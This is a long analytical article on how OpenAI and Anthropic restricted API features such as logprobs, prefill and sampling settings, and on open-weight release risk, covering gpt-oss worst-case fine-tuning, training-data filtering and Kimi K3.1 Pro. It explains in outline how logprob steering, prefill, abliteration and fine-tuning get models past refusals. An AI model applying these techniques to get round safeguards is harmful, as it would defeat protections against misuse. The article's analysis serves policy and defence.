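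Attacks that need fewer complete distributions are more practical. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the distributions for several successive tokens to recover a hidden prompt, such as a developer's private instructions to the model. The method can compress each distribution without losing information because the outputs occupy such a small space.

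## How commercial APIs narrowed between 2024 and 2026

In March 2024, OpenAI and Google stopped customers from combining logprobs with a logit bias, but OpenAI kept both as separate options. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have removed some options from many of their newer models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, returns no logprobs and accepts no custom temperature. Anthropic no longer lets customers write the start of an answer on its newer Claude models, and several of them accept only the default sampling settings. These changes block some steering methods, but security was not necessarily the motive. Anthropic cites distillation as the reason for one of its changes, and neither company explains the others in its release notes.

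### What customers can use now

The table shows what OpenAI and Anthropic offered in autumn 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers moving to the GPT-6 models, on OpenAI's general API reference, and on Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

| Models | Logprobs | Logit bias | Temperature and top-p | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | No | Support varies by model | No | No option listed |
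| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna (September 2026), GPT-6.1 Terra (October 2026) | Only with reasoning off | Support varies by model | Only with reasoning off | No option listed |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 (October 2026) | Up to 20 tokens | −100 to 100 | Yes | No option listed |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | None announced | None announced | Default values only | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (November 2026) | None announced | None announced | Yes | No |

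Anthropic's API offered neither logprobs nor a logit bias when researchers compared providers in early 2024, and its release notes from mid-March to November 2026 do not announce either.

Google allowed more in the most recent outside tests, where Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro returned five logprobs per token and continued partly written answers. The JULI attack depended on both features. Some hosts of open-weight models return logprobs, but most of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested in 2025 did not. A customer who needs logprobs from an open-weight model can download it instead.

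Access also narrows when a provider retires old models. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which many of the studies described above relied on. That month the main versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date, so customers could still get logprobs from OpenAI by choosing one of these older, less capable models.

### OpenAI's restrictions follow reasoning

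OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, according to a reply in the developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. GPT-5 also lacked them in August 2025, and requests for them returned an error that reasoning models did not support logprobs.

OpenAI also offered a non-reasoning chat version of GPT-5. A developer who tried each option reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that it accepted temperature and logit bias settings but did not allow logprobs. Customers could therefore change the probabilities without seeing them, which the slower of the 2024 extraction attacks could exploit.

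The next few models were less consistent. GPT-5.2 reasoned only when a customer asked it to, and when it wasn't reasoning it accepted a temperature and top-p, according to a table that developers compiled in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. Logprobs also returned, but unreliably. One developer reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.1 returned up to five likely tokens per position, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob but gave a server error when asked for two or more likely tokens. Another developer later got 20 likely tokens from GPT-5.4, but the request still failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

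Users ran these tests, and the mixed results within a single thread look more like a fault than a policy. One participant complained that the API should either return logprobs or indicate clearly that they were unavailable.

Developers using GPT-6 must remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never accept these options. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the restriction, without explanation, among the changes to consider when moving to Astra.

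GPT-6 Sol and its smaller relatives accept requests for logprobs once the customer turns reasoning off, so this pattern is more likely connected to reasoning than to fear of attacks. OpenAI returns a model's reasoning to customers only in encrypted form, and logprobs for those tokens would reveal what the encryption hides. But OpenAI could avoid that by returning logprobs for the final answer alone, so the need to hide reasoning doesn't fully explain the pattern either.

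### What Anthropic removed in 2026

Anthropic ended prefill with Claude 4.6 in early 2026. A developer writing as ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there was no deprecation period and that code using prefill began to return errors. Anthropic's migration guide recommended structured outputs or rewritten prompts. ProAndMax published a small program that intercepts a prefill and turns it into an instruction to begin the answer with those words. This keeps old code running but gives the customer less control, because a model can ignore an instruction but not text already in its answer.

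Anthropic then restricted the sampling settings, starting with Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, which returns an error if a customer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. It extended the restriction to Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October. In August it also removed the three settings from the main methods of its Python library.

In September, Anthropic began to drop forced tool use, which let developers make a model call a tool (an outside function, such as a database search) instead of replying in text. Fable 5.1 lost the option on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers to explain in the prompt when a tool applies, and to use a strict mode that guarantees the format of any call. OpenAI's API reference still lists an option to force a tool call.

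Anthropic gives no reasons for these three removals in its release notes. The removals are not limited to models that always reason. Sonnet 4.6 lost prefill although its reasoning was off by default, and Sonnet 5.5 returns an error for forced tool use although customers can turn off the reasoning that comes before an answer. Some of the removals would be easier to explain if they applied only to models that always reason, since a model that must reason first has no place for an opening written by the customer.

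Security could explain two of the removals. Prefill lets an attacker write the model's opening words to get past a refusal, and forced tool use prevents the model from refusing in ordinary text.

The limits on sampling settings may be related to watermarking. Anthropic adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-generated, to the output of several models. According to its release notes, the watermark may be missing on Sonnet 4.6 if the customer changes the sampling settings. Text watermarks commonly alter how software draws tokens, so custom settings could interfere with them. However, Anthropic restricted the settings on Opus 4.7 in April, more than six months before it listed a watermark for that model, so watermarking is at best a guess at the original motive.

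Fixed sampling settings stop attacks that work by varying the temperature, but an attacker can still send the same request many times.

### Preserved thinking and distillation

Anthropic does explain its restrictions on editing a conversation. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning to the customer as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software sends the block back with the rest of the conversation at each turn, so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how people exploited this by changing the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

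On Opus 5, the API already rejected thinking blocks that a customer had edited, reordered or partly removed. The newer check also returns an error if the standing instructions, the tools or any message before the block has changed. Developers can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, and Claude then answers without that reasoning.

The rule applies to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among them. The rule applies to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which were released on 9 November.

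Anthropic gives distillation as the reason. It says that distillers work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that systems trained on Claude's reasoning can gain its abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Preventing distillation also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping rivals from copying its models.

Preserved thinking is one of several measures against distillation. On most of the affected models, only the account that created a thinking block, or one linked to it, can use it. This makes transcripts less useful to distillers who move to new accounts after a ban, and it protects private information if a transcript leaks. The API also drops thinking blocks created by the most advanced models when a conversation moves to a less capable one. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and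 Mythos 5, Fable 5 also has classifiers that look for distillation attempts.

The main burden on honest developers is rewriting software. Programs often summarise the early turns of a long conversation, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through, and any of these edits can now cause an error. Dropping the blocks avoids the error but can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude generates. Anthropic offers its own ways to summarise conversations and change tools without causing the error.

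The rule does little against decoding-time steering. It protects Claude's reasoning, and a customer who accepts losing that reasoning can still rewrite earlier messages. Logprobs help with both steering and distillation, so concern about copying could be behind other restrictions. However, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given it as the reason for removing sampling settings or, in OpenAI's case, logprobs.

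### What developers and auditors lose

The developer who started the forum thread about GPT-5 had used logprobs to judge how far to trust answers that a model generated from retrieved documents. After moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, the developer had to remove the logprobs request and asked what other measure of confidence was available.

Repeated sampling is one substitute for log-probabilities. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.9, asking 100 times and counting the results typically gives an estimate within about 0.03 of that. This is accurate enough for many purposes, but it costs 100 times as much as one request. It can also be impractical for long answers, because the wording varies each time and the developer has to decide which answers count as the same.

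For a model that reasons, though, logprobs may be less useful than on older models. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, and that once it has finished reasoning it gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. The logprobs of any single answer would then suggest near-certainty, and it would take repeated sampling to reveal the 70/30 split. Developers who ask for logprobs on reasoning models might therefore be disappointed by them, which weakens the case that removing them did great harm.

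Losing logprobs is more serious for anyone who studies rare behaviour. A tester needs about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. If the API lists the first token of that response, a single request shows it with a logprob of −9.2. Testers also need logprobs to measure how close a model came to complying with a harmful request, and to use the cheapest known method of detecting unannounced changes to a model.

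Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors' access was already too shallow. They said that auditors who can test only inputs and outputs may miss serious problems, while white-box access allows stronger attacks, closer study of a model's internal workings and tests of how it behaves after fine-tuning. Logprobs gave any paying customer a form of grey-box access without the developer's permission, though they were no substitute for white-box access. An auditor who uses GPT-6 Astra through the public API now has only black-box access. Fixed sampling settings also make it harder to repeat older evaluations, many of which used a low temperature to reduce random variation.

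Providers can allow deeper audits without giving every customer the same access. An auditor can work under a contract, on the provider's own machines if necessary. But the provider then decides who may examine its model, which matters most when the findings might embarrass it.

### Designs between full access and none

A provider could return fewer logprobs. Cutting the list from 20 tokens to five would achieve little, because JULI needs only five. Returning only the chosen token's logprob would be a bigger change. The developer with the retrieved documents would still have a confidence score, but an attacker would not see the other candidate tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only the chosen token's logprob in the forum survey, apparently by accident.

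Even a single logprob can help an attacker search for a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. If a new wording lowers the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.99 to 0.60, that token's logprob falls from −0.01 to −0.51, so the attacker can tell that the wording helped even though the model still refused.

If a provider rounded each logprob to the nearest 0.1, the probabilities customers calculate from them would be off by at most about 5% of their value. This is accurate enough for most classification, although every probability above about 0.95 would appear as 1. Rounding would hide the numerical precision of the logits and make small changes to a model harder to detect, but it would do almost nothing to protect refusals. LINT uses only the order of the tokens, and a steering method that has to overcome refusal odds of 99 to 1 must shift the logits by about 4.6, so an error of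 0.05 hardly matters.

A more promising design returns logprobs but does not let customers continue a partly written answer. This would block LINT and JULI but still allow classification, confidence scores and change detection. It would not prevent distillation or stop attackers from using logprobs to improve their prompts. For a provider concerned mainly about token-by-token steering, it removes the most dangerous combination of features with little effect on ordinary users. Developers who used prefill for formatting would lose the most, but structured outputs now cover much of that need.

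Providers already commonly offer access for vetted users, but they use it to relax restrictions on subject matter. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but lacks some of its safeguards, and Anthropic initially gave it only to selected partners that defend critical software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security professionals access to its general models and, after separate approval, to models trained for work such as penetration testing. A similar programme offers GPT-6 Rosalind to life-science researchers.

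None of these programmes is known to include logprobs or control over decoding. Anthropic's vetted customers still face many of the restrictions placed on the public. Mythos 5 rejects prefill, Mythos 5.1 rejects forced tool use, and Mythos 5.2 enforces preserved thinking on every account. The closest precedent for research access is Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, through which researchers can ask to keep using Opus 4.1 after its retirement in August 2026.

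Providers could use the same approval process to give auditors logprobs. Because there would be few accounts, unusual patterns would be easier to notice. Providers have also begun to track individual users behind a shared account. OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each user, and since October 2026 Anthropic has let companies that resell its models identify their customers, so that Anthropic can restrict one customer without cutting off the whole company. Vetting would also make limits on repeated requests easier to enforce, because an attacker could not simply open more accounts. However, it would exclude researchers whom the provider does not know or does not like.

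Output classifiers check what a model writes instead of restricting how customers use it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers for cyber and biology misuse that run while the model is generating. They can block an answer or pause it for several seconds while they check it. Fable 5 has similar classifiers, and a request that triggers one can go to a less capable model. Anthropic concluded from its own and outside tests that Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

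These classifiers also stop legitimate work. OpenAI warns that they may interrupt defensive security research because it can initially look like an attack. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests refused before any output in three categories, including biology and attempts to extract reasoning, because it had measured few false positives there. It did not include cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives are more common in that category.

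A classifier can detect steered text only if it is given enough of the text. JULI requests single tokens, so to detect an attack like it, a provider would have to check the partly written answer in each request as well as the reply. The classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic describe also focus on a few severe dangers, so they would not necessarily stop steering towards fraud or abuse. If a provider offered logprobs again, classifiers would reduce the risk most where harmful answers could do the greatest damage.

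## Releasing weights: gpt-oss, filtered training data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A provider worried about steering can withdraw logprobs or prefill from its API, but a developer that publishes weights can no longer restrict access this way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) points out that a developer can stop offering the files but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can share.

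The developer therefore has to judge before release how much harm the model could do without its safeguards. OpenAI tried to measure that harm for gpt-oss in 2025. Researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to limit it by controlling what a model learns. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a milder version of this approach on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

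### What steering adds to changing the weights

A user with the weights can also remove refusals by fine-tuning the model or by editing its weights directly. Direct editing, often called abliteration, needs no training run. The user finds the internal activity that accompanies refusals and changes the weights so that the model no longer produces it. Both methods are in use. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites three "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek models published by others, including one produced by abliteration.

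| Method | Work before use | Extra cost of each answer | Knowledge it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A training run on the large model | Almost none | Whatever the training data contain |
| Direct weight edit | A calculation on the large model | None | None |
| Steering | Obtaining a reward model or a pair of small models | The guide runs alongside the large model | Only what the guide knows |

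Steering offers an attacker little on models of moderate size, because fine-tuning them is so cheap. It is more useful on very large models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. At 8 bits each, these fill 2.8 terabytes, the combined memory of 35 processors like the one that runs the larger gpt-oss model. Fine-tuning needs even more memory, because it also involves storing the intermediate results used to calculate each change to the weights. Someone with barely enough memory to run such a model might therefore be able to steer it but not fine-tune it. Few people are in that position, though, because most of those who cannot afford to fine-tune a model this large cannot afford to run it either. They will use a hosting company, which may not return probabilities.

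### Why steering cannot supply missing knowledge

Steering multiplies probabilities that the model already assigns. It can overcome a refusal because the model can usually write the answer once it has started, but it cannot produce facts the model never learned.

Suppose a harmful task has ten points where the model must choose the correct one of four plausible options. A model that knows the subject picks correctly with probability 0.9 each time, and one that doesn't can only guess. Steering raises each model's probability of complying with the request from 0.01 to 0.90.

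| | Model that knows the subject | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each correct choice | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Complies and gets all ten right, unsteered | 0.35% | 1 in 105 million |
| Complies and gets all ten right, steered | 31% | 1 in 1.2 million |

Steering makes both models 90 times more likely to succeed, but only the first becomes dangerous. A stronger setting would not help the second if the two small models that guide it equally lack the relevant knowledge, because the ratio between their probabilities is then about 1 for every option, and raising it to a higher power barely changes it.

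A guide model trained on the subject could supply the missing facts, but then the attacker could query the guide directly. In the proxy-tuning experiments, a large model steered by a small coding model scored slightly lower on data-science problems than the small model alone.

A safeguard that removes knowledge should hold up against steering much better than one that only trains the model to refuse, but there are exceptions. The large model and the guide may each have part of the answer. A capable model can also derive some facts from others, and Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues showed that steering can bring out longer reasoning in a model without reasoning training. A user can also paste the missing information into the prompt.

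### Comparing a release with what already exists

Much of the information a language model can provide is also in libraries and on the web. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue for measuring marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They set out six steps for assessing it and apply them to software that finds security flaws automatically.

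| Step | Their assessment in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to state-sponsored groups, use a model to find flaws in software |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools for this |
| Existing defences | Defenders use the same tools to find and fix flaws first, and companies reward people who report them |
| Marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model |
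| Ease of defending | Models also help defenders, who have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep the best tools, and better models do not upset the balance between attack and defence |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, there were already documented victims, and good defences were hard to find. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps.

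The security assessment has become less reliable because its last assumption no longer seems to hold. Open-weight models can now write working attacks on recently discovered flaws, as the Kimi results show. This is a reason to repeat the assessment for each generation of models, which the method allows.

The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues say that if the comparison is with a closed model, the assessor must check how well that model's safeguards work instead of assuming that they do. If an attack such as JULI gets harmful answers from the closed model through its API, the baseline is higher, so an equally capable open model adds less risk. If the provider then removes logprobs and blocks the attack, the same open model adds more.

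A more serious objection is that small increments accumulate. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best earlier one, and developers consider any increase under five points acceptable. Every release passes, and after ten releases open models have gained 30 points. Wallace and colleagues give this warning about their own method and recommend considering absolute risk as well. For example, a developer could set a level of ability that no open release may exceed, whatever else is available. But once someone else has published a model above that level, holding back prevents less harm.

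*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users can fine-tune the model afterwards. It recommends setting triggers for new evaluations, and notes that most assessments still don't systematically compare models with a baseline. Developers can't recall released weights, but they can use later evaluations to warn defenders and inform the next release.

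Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions. It leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

Before OpenAI's study, developers of open models such as Gemma and Llama mostly estimated harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of the harm an open model could do, because anyone can remove its refusals. Wallace and colleagues, all at OpenAI, instead fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could and measured the result before release. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

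They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and general ability did not suffer. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and answer expert questions, including a set about finding errors deliberately added to laboratory protocols.

The comparison models were OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat.

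| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
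| Four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

The third row shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do after fine-tuning. The released gpt-oss scored zero on that test because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the experts on debugging protocols.

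Fine-tuning improved the model's hacking much less. After the team trained it on 264 security puzzles, its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model tested scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from poor time management or clumsy use of tools.

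OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025.

The team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, so the table probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them. In biology, however, they compared it with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. The public could not use that version, so the comparison may understate the risk that gpt-oss added beyond the o3 available to customers.

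### Did the study cover decoding?

The study covered repeated sampling but not steering. Wallace and colleagues asked the model each biology question many times and took the most common answer, which did not raise the score. For security puzzles, they had the model generate several possible next actions and select the best, which helped little. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but it would be hard to do while trying to break into a live system unnoticed.

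None of these methods changes the logits. Leaving out logit steering probably made little difference to the biology result. Steering the model past its refusals could not have added much, because fine-tuning had already removed them, and the guide could have added knowledge only if it had been more capable in biology than a 120-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose. The team does mention combining gpt-oss with other language models as one method that might have raised its scores.

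Steering matters more when a developer has tested the model only as released, because a low rate of harmful answers in that test doesn't measure what the model would write under steering. A worst-case study avoids this problem by removing the model's refusals first and then measuring how much harmful capability remains.

The reassuring security result applies to the models of August 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected even small open models might eventually reach the High level if progress continued. They said safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model for particular tasks.

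### Removing knowledge before training

Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it survives an outsider's changes to the weights. Most attempts to build such safeguards have modified a finished model, and users have been able to undo the changes in several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model would never learn it.

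*Deep Ignorance* trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A simple program flagged any training document that contained at least two terms common in biological research with possible military or terrorist uses. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A weaker filter used a small classifier in the last phase of training to restore documents it judged harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

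The team tested for the missing knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each option separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no measurable loss in unrelated subjects.

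The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained resistant more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, the defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

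Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 at an illustrative price of $3 an hour per processor. OpenAI's study, by contrast, assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions. The experiments therefore show that filtering defeats cheap tampering, but a rich attacker with the right documents might still succeed.

OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model trained on the full datasets, after removing both models' refusals. The two did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had no noticeable effect, probably because many facts appear in several documents and a model can learn them from half of those. Deep Ignorance, by contrast, removed nearly everything on the subject.

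### When the information is in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so a user could get around the filter by connecting the model to a search engine.

Circuit breaking prevented this, even when the answer was in the prompt. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But every combination failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

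O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, in which case the model adds little. This argument is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, where the model could save its user months by finding and combining hundreds of papers.

The tests did not include decoding-time steering, and nobody appears to have tested it against data filtering and circuit breaking together. Steering alone should not restore the missing facts, for the reason given above. But it might weaken the circuit breaking that stops a model from using supplied documents, since JULI partly overcame circuit breaking when the attacker had the weights.

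The models were also small and were not trained as chatbots or agents. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of facts rather than the ability to carry out a plan. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related subjects that the filter left in.

Developers of closed models could also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, then connect the model to a database of that knowledge for vetted users only. Teaching the model falsehoods seems less promising. When O'Brien and colleagues added invented biology to the training data, test scores on the real subject often went up, possibly because the models got better at guessing.

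### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI filtered a model that is close to the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with far more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks. K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

As this training progressed, the model also got steadily better at attacking software. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot attributes this to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

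It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program despite its built-in protections. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
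|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it left most of the ability in place, and an attacker could make up for the loss by retrying. If all tasks were equally hard, the released model would succeed in about 43% of single attempts and on more than 90% of tasks within five attempts. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so reaching 90% would take more attempts than that, but the removal would still mainly delay attackers rather than stop them.

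The removal made a bigger difference by the marginal-risk test, because DeepSeek's model was already public. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open-weight score in this table by almost five points, but the released model fell almost five points short of that score. It still scored 48 points higher than Moonshot's previous release, so whether the release counts as an increase depends on the baseline.

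Moonshot says that its open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This principle allows open models to improve as fast as closed ones, with a lag, so it doesn't resolve the objection that increments accumulate. It also treats equal ability as equal risk, although the provider of a closed model can monitor its users and ban them.

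K3.1 Pro's refusals may offer little further protection. In an evaluation of Kimi K3 published by NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government testers found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. In a simulated corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. If K3.1 Pro's refusals are as weak, an attacker does not need to steer it.

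Filtering had a much larger effect in biology than in hacking, partly because of timing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before training began, whereas Moonshot started from a model that had already finished pretraining and could solve a third of the tasks. The subjects also differ. Biological weapons research involves specific facts, which a developer can leave out of the training data, but exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding how programs work, which a model needs to be good at coding.

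Moonshot's figures don't show whether further training would restore the lost ability. The removed material is mostly ordinary security content, so a user could collect similar data and either fine-tune the model on it or train a small guide to steer the model. The guide would need enough skill of its own to improve the model's output, and a small model is unlikely to match one with 2.8 trillion parameters. Fine-tuning therefore looks like the greater threat from anyone who can afford it.

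### The case for openness

Supporters of open weights value the same freedom that makes steering possible. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a closed model's developer alone decides what the model may say to any user, while open weights let others set different limits. A hospital or bank can adapt an open model to its own records without sending them to another company. Researchers can study a model's internals, or switch off safety filters that would interfere with an experiment on toxic speech.

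Reproducibility is another strong argument for releasing weights. Scientists can still run an open-weight model such as Llama 2, but they cannot repeat an experiment on a closed model after the provider retires it, as OpenAI did with several models used in steering studies. However, Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing the origin of a model's biases also requires its training data, which most developers of open models do not publish.

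Businesses mostly emphasise cost and control. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked US lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (World Economic Forum, 2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection writes that about 88% of US companies' AI API use goes to three providers. Kostanyan sees open models as a way for countries and companies to own their AI infrastructure instead of renting it.

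Moonshot's security argument is that open models help defenders, including teams that check old code that rarely gets a professional review. A defender may also be unable to send confidential code to an outside provider. The strength of the argument depends on whether defenders fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, but Moonshot's test measured only attack.

In the United States, competition with China has become another reason to release weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable ones are Chinese and users will otherwise build on those. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for developers who publish weights. On this view, if American developers held back,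 powerful open models would still be released, but by developers elsewhere who take less care.

### What governments have decided

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended against restricting open weights because it found too little evidence of added risk. It advised the government to keep gathering evidence so that it could act if the risk grew. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases.

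The European Union's AI Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a certain amount of training computation. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how developers can meet their duties. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, open or closed, so publishing the weights does not excuse a developer from assessing the risks. The code also has its own marginal-risk rule, under which developers need not follow its commitment on protecting a model from theft if a more capable one is already available to download.

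An executive order in June 2026 let the US government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. The White House described the testing scheme to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the scheme is voluntary and exempts open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) ("White House AI review excludes US open-weight models") adds that it covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that open-weight models could face review later if their abilities jump.

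The exemption leaves out the releases for which advance testing matters most. A provider can fix or withdraw a closed model if a test after release finds a problem, but for an open model, a test before release is the last chance to prevent the harm. The exemption is understandable if open models are less capable, but the gap is small. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute warns that open models' growing abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

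Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework for the American scheme, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hedlin wants the government to make open weights a strategic priority, but it has not done so. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that open weights are missing from the White House's August list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

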